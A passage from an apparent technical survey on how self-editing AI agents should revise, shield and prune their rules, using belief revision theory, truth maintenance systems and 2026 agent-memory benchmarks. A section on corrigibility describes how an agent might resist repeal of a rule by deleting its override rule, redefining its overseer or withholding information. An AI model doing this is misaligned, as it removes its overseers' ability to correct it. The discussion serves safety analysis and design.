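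The figures show that an agent can keep rewriting itself for months while a review process rejects many of its edits. They provide little evidence about the protected core. The paper doesn't report how many of the blocked edits, if any, targeted the constitution, so we can't tell whether its protection was ever tested. It also omits how often an operator tried to shut the agent down. Hope is a single agent, and there was no comparison agent without a protected core. Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewing models may share Hope's blind spots.

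### What if a shielded rule is wrong?

The best argument for a shield is that an agent can be persuaded of almost anything one step at a time. In the earlier example with numerical strengths, a single confirmation from the finance director raised r2 enough that the agent sent customer data to the auditor. If r1 had been shielded, no number of confirmations would have had that effect. The agent also doesn't have to find the flaw in every clever argument for breaking r1, because even an argument it finds convincing cannot change the rule.

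Good arguments cannot change a shielded rule either. Suppose the agent discovers that outside contractors can read its log, so that it exposes customer data every time it follows rule r4. The agent could suspend an unshielded rule immediately, but because r4 is shielded, it must keep logging customer data, and each entry makes the leak worse. The officer who shielded r4 was trying to protect customers and could not have known what would happen to the log.

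One alternative is to give a rule a very high rank. The agent could then give up r4 on strong enough evidence, but a persistent or dishonest person could try to supply that evidence. This seems too risky for r1, since the agent cannot take back data it has sent. The choice is less clear for r4, because a gap in the log may matter less than a leak.

Another option is to shield a rule against the agent but not against its operators. The formal theory has one set of retractable sentences, but an agent's software can keep a separate set for each person who may edit the list. For the office agent, the data protection officer could be allowed to change r1, r4, the ranking, the list of shielded rules and the definition of customer data. The agent could only propose changes to these. It could edit r5 and r6 by itself, and colleagues could only suggest edits. When the agent found contractors reading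 the log, it would tell the officer, who could repeal r4 the same day.

This arrangement relies on the agent being able to identify the officer. If a message signed "data protection officer" were enough, the colleague could repeal r1 by signing a message that way. Ouroboros has a separate authenticated channel for its operator, and its supervisor program handles the emergency stop command before the agent sees it. The arrangement also relies on the officer's judgement, since protection against the agent does not protect against a mistaken operator.

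### Would the agent let others correct it?

Suppose the office agent has one more rule, k: "The data protection officer may change any rule, and the agent does not interfere." If the agent can delete k, the officer's power over the other rules lasts only as long as the agent chooses to keep k.

Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong stated the general problem in *Corrigibility* (2015). They call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. An agent with goals normally has a reason to resist, because it will probably achieve less of what it now wants if someone changes its goals or switches it off. They analyse an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, but it should not try to cause or prevent the press. It should also preserve this behaviour when it modifies itself or builds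 other systems. None of the proposals they examined met all these requirements.

Whether the office agent has a reason to resist the repeal of r1 depends on how it understands the rule. As written, r1 concerns only what the agent itself sends. An agent that treats r1 as a limit on its own actions can let the officer repeal it, because the agent sends nothing by allowing the repeal. But an agent that treats r1 as a goal, to keep customer data inside the company, will expect more data to leave after the repeal, and so has a reason to prevent it and to delete k if k stands in the way. Shielding r1 doesn't remove this reason, and could strengthen it if the agent concludes that r1 matters more than anything else.

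A shield on k stops the agent from deleting k, the most direct form of resistance. The agent could still change who counts as the data protection officer, unless that definition is shielded too. It could also leave every rule intact and not mention the contractors reading the log. Belief revision theory doesn't cover this, because it describes which sentences an agent keeps, not how the agent tries to influence the people who might change them.

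Razzhigaev and colleagues make a similar distinction in the design of Ouroboros. The agent may develop its own ways to preserve its work, but a supervisor outside the agent must always be able to halt, replace or roll it back. They describe an incident in which nearly all of the agent's uncommitted files were deleted, and a rescue mechanism built earlier started up before an operator reset the system. They don't regard this as resistance to the operator. But code that preserves an agent's work can also start running just when someone is trying to undo that work, so the supervisor's authority must not depend on the agent's cooperation. For the same reason, complaints about r1 and r4 should have a way to reach the officer without going through the agent.

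## What becomes of rules that rested on a retracted one?

Under base revision, when the office agent drops r2, the rule to send the weekly report to the auditor, it also loses whatever only r2 implied. But agents often write their conclusions down. Suppose that months ago the agent added this entry:

f: Prepare an auditor copy of the weekly report every Friday.

The agent derived f from r2 and from t, the fact that the company finishes the report on Fridays. Although r2 is gone, f is still on the list, so every Friday the agent makes a copy, which may now contain customer data, for someone who must not receive it.

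None of the operations described so far removes f. The rule contradicts nothing and belongs to no q-kernel, so under Relevance, the postulate that protected r5 and r6, the agent may not drop it even though it has lost its purpose. A low rank makes no difference, because maxi-adjustment keeps any rule that isn't in conflict. To recognize f as obsolete, the agent has to know why it wrote f, which the list doesn't record.

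### Keeping track of reasons

A truth maintenance system, or TMS, records such reasons. According to McAllester (1990), in *Truth Maintenance*, the idea comes from a master's thesis that Jon Doyle wrote at MIT in 1978, which described the TMS as an independent module that maintains beliefs for a separate problem-solving program. It works as follows:

1. The problem solver draws a conclusion and passes it to the TMS with its reasons. The TMS stores a node for each sentence and a justification that connects the conclusion to the reasons. Temple University's *Problem Solving and Truth Maintenance Systems* explains that each node lists both the justifications that support it and those it helps to support.
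2. A justification can require some sentences to be believed and others not to be. The agent's reason for f might require r2 and t, and also require that it not believe "the auditor is on leave". A premise needs no further reasons.
3. The TMS labels a sentence IN if at least one of its justifications is satisfied, and OUT otherwise. Sentences may not support each other in a circle.
4. When the agent withdraws a premise, the TMS labels it OUT and looks at every sentence whose support used it. A sentence with another satisfied justification stays IN. Any other becomes OUT, and the TMS then checks the sentences that depended on that one.

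Suppose the agent has also noted g, "keep an hour free on Friday afternoons", because it needs the time to make the copy. The last column of the table adds m, the fact that the company's own audit committee reads the same copy.

| Entry | Recorded reason | Before | r2 withdrawn | r2 withdrawn, with m as another reason for f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r2 | Premise | IN | OUT | OUT |
| t | Premise | IN | IN | IN |
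| f | r2 and t | IN | OUT | IN |
| g | f | IN | OUT | IN |

In the last column, f should survive because the committee still needs the copy after r2 is withdrawn. An agent that deleted everything it had ever derived from r2 would leave the committee without its copy. But m, the other reason for f, has to be independent of r2. If the committee reads the copy only to approve it before the auditor sees it, m also rests on r2, and f should go too.

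The records also help when the agent finds a contradiction. *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) describes dependency-directed backtracking, which follows the justifications back to the assumptions behind a belief. For a weekly report with customer data, it reaches r1, r2, r3, r4 and the news p, but it doesn't determine which of them to give up, so the agent still needs a ranking.

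Johan de Kleer proposed a different kind of TMS in *An Assumption Based TMS* (1986). He describes the conventional system as storing past inferences, so that the problem solver does not have to repeat them, and keeping the database free of contradictions. His version labels each sentence with the smallest sets of assumptions that support it, so the label of f would be {r2, t} and {m}. It also records the sets that lead to a contradiction, called nogoods. For the report these are {r1, r2, p} and {r3, r4, p}, the kernels that an earlier section found by logic.

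If the agent drops r2, it only has to check whether it still accepts everything in one of the sets attached to f. If it later restores r2, the set {r2, t} supports f again without any new inference. The agent can also compare the results of dropping r1 and dropping r2 before it drops either. However, the number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of assumptions.

### Must a rule go when its reasons go?

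Philosophers disagree about whether the agent should give up f. On a foundations theory, an agent should give up a belief that has lost all its reasons. On a coherence theory, it may keep the belief until something counts against it. Alechina, Jago and Logan, in *Resource-bounded belief revision and contraction*, group AGM theory with coherence theories because it lets an agent keep a belief after giving up its only justification, provided the belief is consistent with the rest.

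Under the coherence view, the agent doesn't have to remember as much. People forget why they believe most things, and Chakrabarti attributed the growth of instruction files to maintainers forgetting why an instruction is there. If the office agent had to drop every rule whose reason it had not recorded, it might lose r1. A rule can also acquire a use that nobody wrote down, as f would if the committee started reading the copy without telling the agent.

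If the agent waits for a challenge to f, one may never come, because nobody complains about an unread copy in a folder until it leaks. A sensible compromise is to keep entries without recorded reasons as premises, and to withdraw any other entry only when all its recorded reasons have failed.

Pollock and Gillies go further in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, arguing that postulates about belief sets cannot describe rational revision. People hold beliefs because of arguments, and later information can defeat an argument either by rebutting its conclusion, which gives a reason to deny it, or by undercutting the step that led to it. If an object looks red and we then learn that red lights are shining on it, we lose our reason to think it is red but gain no reason to think it isn't. Vacuity requires us to keep believing it is red, because the news about the lights is consistent with that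 belief. Dropping r2 affects f in much the same way, since it removes the reason for making the copy without giving a reason against it.

Their main argument concerns K * p, the result of revising K by p:

1. News comes with some argument for it. Two arguments for the same p can undermine different old beliefs, so K and p together don't determine what to believe next.
2. We could keep only the beliefs that survive every possible argument for p, but then every belief that could be false would go. For any such belief x, someone might learn p from evidence that x is false, together with evidence that p is true if x is false.
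3. The input therefore has to be an argument and not just a sentence.
4. K is also too poor a starting point. Two people can have the same beliefs with different degrees of support, and the same argument may then change one person's mind and not the other's.

A rejected conclusion can still affect what we should believe. Suppose Smith and Jones, whom we trust equally, each accuse the other of lying, so we suspend judgement. If Smith then says it is raining, we shouldn't believe it, even though "Smith is a liar" is not among our beliefs. Pollock and Gillies conclude that revision should operate on the whole network of arguments, including the defeated ones, as it does in Pollock's program OSCAR.

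Abe and Bob showed that a belief set can leave out something important, and even the office agent's written list can do so. Two agents could have identical lists that include r2 and f, though one derived f from r2 and the other wrote it for the committee. If both drop r2, only the first should drop f. No function that takes just the list and the sentence to be removed can give both results, because the list doesn't record where f came from.

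The best reply is that AGM theory leaves the outcome to a selection function rather than to the belief set alone, and an agent can base that function on its reasons. Its recorded arguments then determine what it does within the limits set by the postulates. Alechina and colleagues offer some evidence that recorded arguments and the postulates are compatible. Their agent stores simple facts, the rules it used to derive them and the justifications connecting them. To give up a fact, it removes at least one premise from each justification, working backwards until the fact no longer follows. They prove that this operation meets all the basic contraction postulates except Recovery. It also runs in linear time, which is fast enough for a working agent.

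The agent can also use the same records to rank its beliefs. Alechina and colleagues rank a justification as high as its weakest premise and a belief as high as its strongest justification. If r2 has rank 2 and t and m have rank 3, then f has rank 2 without the committee and rank 3 with it.

This answers only part of the objection. The agent in their model retracts facts but never rules, and its logic is much weaker than classical logic. It starts a retraction only when it finds a fact together with its negation, so news about red lights would not prompt it to do anything. The reply also leaves the conflict with Relevance unresolved. An agent can avoid that conflict by treating r1 to r6 as its rule base and f as a stored conclusion, which it keeps only while the base and the known facts support it. To do this, it has to mark f as derived when it writes f down.

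### Do language models notice?

Perhaps a language model could do without such records by detecting when an old entry no longer makes sense. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested this with 400 scenarios, each placed in a conversation of up to 150,000 tokens. In one, a user talks about cycling to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The later remark doesn't mention cycling, but a plan for this week's commute should take the injury into account.

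Each scenario has three questions. One asks directly whether the old information still holds, one takes it for granted, and one requests help that depends on the change. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the models tested, all from early 2026 or before, but got only 55.2% correct overall. When a change in one matter undermined a belief about another, as with the broken leg, Gemini was right 69% of the time if asked directly but only 14% if the question presupposed the old state. An office agent with this weakness could confirm that reports no longer go to the auditor, then make "the usual auditor copy" for a colleague who asked for one.

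Retrieving the new information doesn't solve the problem. Chao and colleagues closely examined LightMem, a memory system. In 60.5% of cases, the three entries it recalled for comparison included the relevant old one, but it judged only 3.3% of those old entries to need an update. Whenever new information arrives, their own prototype, CUPMem, has a model decide whether to keep, replace or retire each related entry, or to mark the matter as unknown. The prototype raised the score of the small model GPT-4o-mini from 8.7% to 68.0%. People designed the topic scheme that CUPMem searches, but the model judges which entries a change affects.

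### Where the links come from

Several systems from 2026 store the links between entries explicitly. They were tested on facts, plans and verdicts, so the results are only indirect evidence about rules of conduct. PACMI, Tether and StateGraph share a first author, Yiqi Wang, so their results are not fully independent.

The problem is easiest when people record which memories depend on which. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, built 100 cases, each with six memories, one new piece of evidence and three questions. Annotations specify that one memory supports a second, which a third uses. When the evidence replaces the first memory, PACMI marks that memory as superseded, the second as needing verification and the third as historical. PACMI answered 99% of the questions correctly, against 90% for the best competitor, a system modelled on the linked notes of A-MEM.

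The links contributed little to that score. When the researchers stopped PACMI from following them, its errors rose from 3 to 11 out of 300, which falls just short of statistical significance. Removing a separate check for outdated assumptions in the question lowered accuracy much more, to 83%. Each case had only six memories, so the answering model usually received the new evidence even without the links. Every case also has the same chain of links, so the test cannot show whether PACMI would withdraw too much from a more complicated memory.

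Links matter more when the agent doesn't see the new evidence. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, by Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), an agent publishes software and other items after checking that they pass verification. A library may pass because the key that signed it is valid. Weeks later, a notice revokes the key without mentioning the library. When Tether, the system under test, stores a verdict, a language model records what the verdict rests on. Before the agent reads its memory, ordinary code follows these links through the whole store and withdraws any verdict whose support has failed.

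The main test had 1,364 items that were unsafe because something they depended on had failed. The agent published 4 of them with Tether and 844 with an otherwise identical memory that had no links. With Tether, it also made 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything. Withdrawing all earlier verdicts after any failure was just as safe but took 32% more checks.

Here the model only had to copy links that the conversation stated, and it recorded almost all of them when they came with the verdict. When they came two verification sessions later, it recorded about two thirds of them, and the agent published 22.1% of the unsafe items. The agent published 1 of 370 items when the links were complete and 40 of 81 when a link was missing. A self-editing agent should therefore record the reason for f in the same edit that adds f.

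Often nobody states the link. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes StateGraph, which has a model propose links from the history and then test each one. For f, the test would be whether the agent would still have grounds for the copy if r2 no longer held and everything else stayed the same. The result determines whether the link is strict, weak or nonexistent. StateGraph withdraws an entry only if a strict link fails and no independent support remains. If a weak link fails and nothing else supports the entry, StateGraph marks the entry as uncertain.

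The researchers wrote 50 cases for this, called StateChangeBench. They scored systems by F1, which combines how many of the affected entries a system withdrew with how many of its withdrawals were right. StateGraph scored 79.5, against 64.3 for a reimplementation of CUPMem and 59.5 for a model that saw the full history. The lead over CUPMem was 6.9 points for entries one step from the change and 26.0 points for entries at least three steps away. Disabling parts of the system shows what each contributes:

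| Version of StateGraph | F1 | Wrongly withdrawn (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 79.5 | 5.2 |
| Accepts proposed links without testing them | 65.9 | 19.0 |
| Ignores independent support | 68.2 | 21.0 |
| Withdraws every entry it reaches | 62.8 | 25.0 |
| Doesn't follow links | 45.6 | 7.0 |

The third row is the most direct evidence that an agent should look for another reason before it drops f. However, the figures are preliminary because the benchmark is small, the researchers ran no significance tests, and their surviving records don't show how many times they ran each version. The same model also both proposes and tests the links, so it can make the same mistake twice. In its first step, StateGraph found only 62.5% of the true links.

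*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also relies on a model to infer links, but checks them when an agent returns to a team with old notes after four colleagues have changed the shared plans. It looks for events during the absence that might undermine a note, then verifies each suspected link in a separate step. On the STALE scenarios in which a change has indirect effects, TRACE beat the best of five simpler policies by 18.5 to 27.5 percentage points, depending on the model. It had no consistent advantage on Memora, a benchmark where updates explicitly replace old information. On a smaller set of STALE scenarios, CUPMem scored 80.6% and TRACE 58.9%, but CUPMem used about four times as many tokens.

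An agent that deletes r2 knows which entry changed, so it has to infer links only for entries whose reasons it didn't record. If it had written one line giving its reason for f when it added f, it would not need to search for the link.

### Why mark a rule as superseded instead of deleting it?

These systems generally change an outdated entry's status and keep its text. One benefit is that the agent can still answer questions about the past, as it can with dated versions of the office agent's file. A system compared with PACMI used a model to rewrite outdated memories in place. It identified the directly outdated memories as well as PACMI did, but it answered only 42% of the historical questions correctly, compared with 100% for PACMI, because it had overwritten the answers.

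The agent can also undo a retraction, for instance when the colleague who reported customer data turns out to have opened the wrong file. If it kept r2 and f with their reasons, it can restore r2, and f and g become valid again, whereas if it deleted r2 and f, it has to reconstruct both. Alechina and colleagues use a simpler version to regain Recovery. Their agent saves its state before a contraction and returns to it if the next operation adds the same fact back.

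Restoring beliefs through their reasons also avoids the worst results of Recovery. If the reader of the novel about Cleopatra learns from a reliable source that she did have a child, a TMS would not restore the beliefs that she had a son and a daughter, because the novel was their only justification and the reader still regards it as fiction. If the reader learned instead that the book was a work of history, both beliefs would return.

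For this to work, the agent should store reasons and compute each entry's status from them when it reads the list. Tether does this, and it counts a withdrawn verdict as passing again only when everything the verdict rests on is in order. When a variant wrote the withdrawals into the memory instead, the share of unsafe items published rose from 0.3% to 2.0%. The model maintaining the memory read those values as if someone had reported them, and left more failed items marked as passing.

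Keeping old entries also allows selective repair. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one finished project, an audit that needs a current receipt, and a joint release that needs both. When the receipt proves invalid, an agent that updates only the receipt makes the right decision about all three. An agent that resets everything also gets the audit and the release right, but may redo the finished project. An agent that failed to save the receipt in its working notes can recover it from the archive.

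Superseded entries can still mislead an agent that sees them, and an agent with little room for notes cannot keep every withdrawn rule in the file it loads. It can move them to an archive outside the prompt, much as TRACE allows rejected notes to remain in an audit store where the returning agent cannot act on them. The archive has to include the links as well as the text. Otherwise, when r2 is restored, the agent will not know to restore f with it.

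## How do fixed caps compare with principled policies?

In belief revision theory, which rules an agent may drop depends on what its rules imply. A cap is a fixed numerical limit that applies to rules regardless of their content. It may limit how many rules an agent stores, how long they are, how many it edits per session, or how long a rule may go unused. Applying a cap doesn't require logical inference or ranking the rules, which is probably why widely used agents have so many caps.

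### Caps in use

The limits in Claude Code and Hermes Agent described earlier are caps on size. The Claude Code Digest (2026), a commentary on the documentation, points out that Claude Code's cap covers only the agent's own notes, and that the software still loads all of CLAUDE.md.

Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, reads instruction files from a project's top folder down to the folder where it is working. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, later files override earlier ones, and Codex stops adding files once their combined size reaches 32 KiB, unless the user changes the limit. When the files exceed that limit, Codex therefore leaves out those closest to the work, which would have overridden the rest, whereas a lawyer would let the more specific rule prevail.

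*MAC* limits the number of rules and the length of each rule. The lists it produced averaged 9 rules and ranged from 3 to 16. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) describes an agent memory with a fixed number of slots. While slots are free, the system splits a slot when it finds strong enough evidence of a conflict within it. Once every slot is in use, it requires stronger evidence, and even then it only logs the conflict, which may never be resolved.

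Some caps limit how much of an agent's memory can change at once. Kumiho, the memory system described in Park's *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (2026), uses a language model to review an agent's memories in the background and recommend which to retire. Its circuit breaker prevents a single run from retiring more than half of the memories it assesses. Operators can set the limit between 10% and 90%, and Park recommends 20% to 30% for medical, legal and financial work. The system in *MIRIX-2.0* (2026) instead caps checking. Each round compares at most a fixed number of new pairs of entries, so the amount of computation depends on recent activity rather than the size of the memory.

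Other caps are based on age or use. Codex can write its own memories. According to Mem0's *how memory works in codex cli*, it considers the 256 most recent sessions by default and prunes any memory it has not recalled for thirty days. OpenAI's *Memories* advises users to keep rules that must always apply in AGENTS.md or other project documents, so such rules should not depend on how often Codex recalls them.

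### A harmless rule pushes out r1

Suppose the office agent may store six rules and drops the oldest when it runs out of room. It wrote r1 to r6 in that order, and now it adds a seventh:

r7: If the item contains customer data, the agent encrypts it.

(The redundant rule that earlier sections called r7 is not on this list.) The new rule is compatible with all the others, but the list is full, so the agent deletes r1, the ban on sending customer data outside.

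Deleting r1 violates Vacuity, which requires an agent to add compatible information without dropping anything. It also violates Relevance, because r1 did not help to imply anything the agent had to give up. The deletion also leaves the conflict in the list unresolved, since r3 and r4 still imply q, the claim that no weekly report contains customer data. If a weekly report containing customer data arrives, the agent will encrypt it and send it to the auditor under r2, with no rule against doing so, and it still won't know whether to log it.

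Even if the agent only restated r5 in different words, it would lose r1 without taking on any new commitment. A colleague who got the agent to write down six trivial notes would remove all its original rules without mentioning customer data.

Removing the oldest rule works slightly better when there is a real conflict. If the agent contracts by q and deletes its oldest rules until q no longer follows, it loses r1, r2 and r3. Relevance allows this because all three help to imply q. But if the agent had written r5 and r6 first, it would have deleted those as well.

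An agent can also handle a full list by refusing new rules, in which case it keeps r1 but never adopts r7. If it instead adds r7 at the end of a file and loads only the first six lines, r7 has no effect, and a person reading the file may not notice. No method can satisfy Vacuity here, because none of the seven rules follows from the other six, so the agent needs seven lines to keep them all.

The agent could get around the cap by putting two rules on one line, but a later contraction would then keep or drop them together. A limit on the length of each rule, as in *MAC*, makes merging rules harder, but it also makes exceptions harder to write, since "send the weekly report to the auditor unless it contains customer data" is longer than r2.

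### One deletion per session

Now suppose the list has room, but the agent may delete only one rule per session. A report with customer data arrives, and the agent has to contract by q. It must break two kernels, {r1, r2} and {r3, r4}, which share no rule, so one deletion is not enough. At the end of the session the list still implies q, which violates Success. If the agent accepts the news about the report anyway, its beliefs are inconsistent. It can break the other kernel in a second session, but with 20 separate conflicts it would need at least 20 sessions.

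Kumiho's stricter settings would have the same effect on such a short list. Thirty percent of six is 1.8, so the agent could retire only one rule per run.

Under the earlier ranking, the agent will eventually drop both r2 and r3, but the order matters. If it drops r2 first, it already withholds customer data between the sessions, and only logging remains unresolved. If it drops r3 first, it still has contradictory instructions about sending the report. The agent also needs to record that the contraction is unfinished, or the next session may not continue it.

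A limit on deletions never forces the agent to delete anything, so it does not interfere with Vacuity, and rules r5 and r6 are as safe as without the limit. Relevance technically fails after the first session, because it requires that the rules the agent keeps no longer imply q, and they still do. The weaker postulate, Core-retainment, holds throughout, and Relevance holds again after the second deletion.

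The limit applies to the number of entries, regardless of their content. If the agent had stored r2 and r3 as one entry, "send the weekly report to the auditor and don't log it", that entry would belong to both kernels, and one deletion would be enough.

### Thirty days without customer data

Pruning by use can delete rules even when the agent has learned nothing new. Suppose the agent deletes any rule that no item has triggered for thirty days, and a month passes without customer data. The weekly report has triggered r2 and r3 four times, but nothing has triggered r1 or r4, so the agent deletes both. Vacuity requires the agent to keep r1 and r4, since nobody has asked it to give anything up.

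The remaining rules no longer imply q, so a search for hidden conflicts would find none. But the next time a weekly report contains customer data, the agent will send it and keep no record. Counting uses is a particularly bad way to judge precautions, because they may be needed only rarely.

*MAC* avoids this problem because it accepts a deletion only if the score improves. If no document in the current batch of eight triggers a rule, deleting that rule should change the score only through random variation in the model's answers, so *MAC* normally keeps it.

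Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Feedback Loop*, also judge rules by evidence instead of age. Their agent predicts share prices from charts. After each batch of about 16 predictions, one component compares the agent's reasoning with and without the rules, in light of what the market did. A second adds these findings to a log for each rule, and a third withdraws rules with consistently bad records. The system keeps the log after withdrawing a rule, so it can still check why it dropped the rule and whether the conditions that suited the rule have returned.

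### Do agents follow short lists better?

A size cap might be worth losing some rules for if agents follow short lists much better than long ones, and several studies from 2026 suggest they do.

In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) had 15 models write short texts that had to meet between 1 and 12 requirements, such as avoiding a certain letter or using exactly three paragraphs. With eight requirements, the models met any given one about 41% of the time, but met all eight only 5.7% of the time. The rate of meeting every requirement fell below half at seven requirements for GPT-5.5, the best model, and at three or fewer for 12 of the 15 models. Failures were nearly independent, so choosing requirements that go well together didn't help. Having the models plan first didn't help either, and letting them correct themselves or try five times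 delayed the decline by only one or two requirements.

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules at once. By 80 rules, no response from any model obeyed every rule, regardless of the rules' format or position in the prompt.

In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) tested GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old model, on the simplest possible rules, each of which replaces one word with another in a meaningless text. The model could follow 37 or 38 rules with 95% accuracy, but only 18 or 19 when every word needed replacing. How often the rules apply therefore matters as well as how many there are. Kutomanov also reviews a 2025 test in which the best of 20 models followed 68% of 500 instructions.

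In most of these tests, all the rules applied to the same answer. By contrast, at most four of the office agent's original rules apply to a weekly report with customer data, even if the file contains many more. Vasileva also found that adding other requirements barely reduced compliance with those that involve a single yes-or-no decision, and most of the office agent's rules are of this kind. The studies therefore suggest a limit on how many rules should govern one task, but they are weaker evidence of how many an agent can store. All the models in Vasileva's test predate August 2026, and newer ones may do better.

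Evidence from practical tasks points the same way. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, tested "skills", folders of written instructions and sometimes scripts that an agent can consult. Across 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and software, skills curated by people raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain depended on how much material there was:

| Skills provided | Gain in success rate (percentage points) |
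|---|---|
| One | 18.0 |
| Two or three | 19.0 |
| Four or more | 10.1 |
| Compact | 19.0 |
| Standard length | 21.5 |
| Detailed | 14.5 |
| Comprehensive | 0.7 |

Different tasks came with different skills, so the tasks may explain some of these differences. *SoK* (2026) quotes earlier figures from the same benchmark, in which comprehensive skills lowered scores by 2.9 points. In the current version, comprehensive skills help very little but no longer lower scores.

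Li and colleagues also had three agents write their own skills before starting work. The agents then scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than they did with no skills, whereas curated skills raised their scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points. Some agents never opened the skills they had written, writing them took effort away from the task, and some skills were wrong but stated with confidence, which a cap on size would not fix. Cui and colleagues found that the same accumulated rules could make predictions worse than having no rules, or much better, depending on whether the system reviewed them. These results support keeping a list short, but not choosing what to remove by age.

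### Limiting the damage from one bad session

The case for limiting edits is stronger. An agent misled by a bad prompt or a malicious message could delete in one session what it took months to learn. In the instruction files that Chakrabarti studied, most deleted instructions disappeared in wholesale rewrites, which a limit on deletions would block.

The AGM postulates don't offer this protection, since they allow an agent to forget everything when new information contradicts its beliefs. Even Relevance allows the office agent to drop all of r1 to r4. A limit of two deletions rules out five of the nine lists that Hansson's postulates allow and leaves the four that lose as little as possible. Reviewers can also examine two deletions more carefully than a rewritten file.

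Park designed Kumiho's circuit breaker for such cases. If the reviewing model recommends retiring more than half of the memories, Park suspects a badly adjusted prompt or corrupted input, so the breaker lets the run retire only half and warns the operator. A neglected memory store can also trigger the breaker, but successive runs will clear the backlog. If 90 of 100 memories are out of date, for example, four runs are enough.

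A persistent fault would work just as quickly. If each run wrongly retired half of what was left, fewer than ten of the 100 memories would remain active after four runs. The limit therefore helps only if someone responds to the warning. Park says halting is the right response to a bad prompt or malicious input, but half of a bad batch can still go through before anyone reviews it. The damage is reversible because Kumiho hides retired memories from the agent without erasing them. Memories that a person has approved are also exempt by default. Park had not yet tested how different limits affect the results.

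### What the principled side costs

Principled policies require a ranking and can also require a lot of computation. If a list has k separate pairs of conflicting rules, it has 2<sup>k</sup> remainders, because each remainder drops one rule from every pair. The office agent's two pairs give four remainders, but a list of 40 rules with 20 such pairs would give 1,048,576.

Deciding whether a list of propositional rules implies a given sentence is co-NP-complete, like AGM revision itself. Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob showed in 1992 that for many revision methods, deciding whether a sentence follows from the revised beliefs is harder. It is complete for Π<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>, a class one level up in the polynomial hierarchy. Roughly, even a program that could instantly tell whether a set of rules was consistent might have to search through exponentially many sets.

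Bernhard Nebel found that his prioritized base revision, which works down a ranked list of rules from the top, is easier to compute when no two rules are tied. The agent then needs only one consistency check per rule and never has to list the remainders.

Finding conflicts between two rules is also manageable. Forty rules form 780 pairs, so the agent can check every pair to find all 20 conflicts, then settle each by comparing two ranks. Adding another rule creates only 40 new pairs to check, and the system in *MIRIX-2.0* similarly looks only at new pairs. Conflicts among three rules take more checks to find, since 40 rules form 9,880 groups of three. If the rules are in ordinary English, each check may require a call to a language model.

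A weaker logic reduces computation time further. Contraction as defined by Alechina and colleagues still takes linear time when the agent chooses what to drop by rank, partly because their agent doesn't reason by cases. Finding the smallest set of beliefs to delete would still take this agent exponential time.

Choosing which beliefs to delete by rank can therefore take little computation even when finding the smallest possible set of deletions takes a lot. Checking whether any contraction fits within a cap on deletions is the harder problem. The agent can avoid it by computing the ranked contraction and counting the deletions, but it may then sometimes conclude that it needs three deletions when two would have been enough.

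Kumiho's contraction takes even less computation. It only has to scan the active entries for the content to be removed, and Park reports that there are usually fewer than 100 active entries. But the scan would miss q in the office agent's case, because q is not written on the agent's list.

Almeida and Casals also review models of revision for agents with limited time and memory. They mention Williams's anytime method and Renata Wassermann's work on such methods. In 2001 Samir Chopra, Rohit Parikh and Wassermann described families of approximate operations and how each departs from the AGM postulates, but left their implementation for later.

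The office agent could save effort by examining only rules that share terms with the news. For the weekly report these are r1 to r4, which have 16 subsets, compared with 64 for the full list. The agent could also use a logic that misses some consequences. Success would then hold only for what the agent can infer, and the agent might think it had given up q when its rules still implied q.

### Combining a cap with a ranking

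An agent can use a full list as an occasion to look for rules that it should drop anyway. When r7 arrives, it could proceed as follows:

1. Delete any rule that the others already imply.
2. If a known conflict remains, contract by ranks to remove it.
3. If the list is still full, move the lowest-ranked unshielded rule to an archive.

Suppose the agent has already seen a weekly report with customer data, so it knows that q is false. Step 1 finds nothing to delete. Step 2 removes r2 and r3, which leaves room for r7. This contraction satisfies Success and Relevance, and adding r7 then removes no other rules, as Vacuity requires. If weekly reports contain only totals, however, the agent should skip step 2, because q is harmless and r2 is still useful. It then has to archive r3 or r6, the two lowest-ranked rules in the earlier ranking. Archiving either one violates Vacuity, but the agent still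 has r1.

An edit limit can determine who approves a change instead of how much may change. The agent works out the whole contraction first and carries it out only if it is within the limit. Otherwise, it leaves the file alone and sends the complete proposal to a person. With a limit of one, the data protection officer would receive a proposal to delete both r2 and r3, along with the reason. Meanwhile, the agent can use its ranking to decide to withhold and log the current report. If the officer approves, the agent makes both deletions at once, so the list is never half repaired. If the officer refuses, the conflict remains, but the officer knows about it.

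This works only if large changes are rare, since an officer who gets a proposal every day may stop reading them.

| Policy | Success: q goes when it should | Vacuity: no conflict, no loss | Relevance: only rules behind q go | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six rules, oldest goes first | No | No, r1 goes | No | Length of the list |
| Six rules, no new ones when full | No | No, r7 stays out | Yes, nothing goes | Length of the list |
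| Unused rules go after thirty days | Only by luck | No, r1 and r4 go | No | Time without use |
| One deletion per session, by rank | After two sessions | Yes | After two sessions | Loss per session |
| Ranked contraction without a cap | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Full list triggers ranked contraction | Yes, for known conflicts | Only if steps 1 and 2 make enough room | Yes, in step 2 | Length of the list |
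| Larger changes go to a person | Once the person approves | Yes | Yes | Loss without review |

The agent can avoid archiving useful rules if the cap applies only to what it loads. It would keep every rule in storage, where the postulates can govern all changes, and load those that fit the task. For instance, the agent would load r1, r4 and r7 whenever an item contained customer data. But it would have to recognize customer data before it saw the rules about it, and if it failed to, r1 would be missing when it was needed. The agent should therefore load r1 for every task.

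## What have tests on language-model agents shown?

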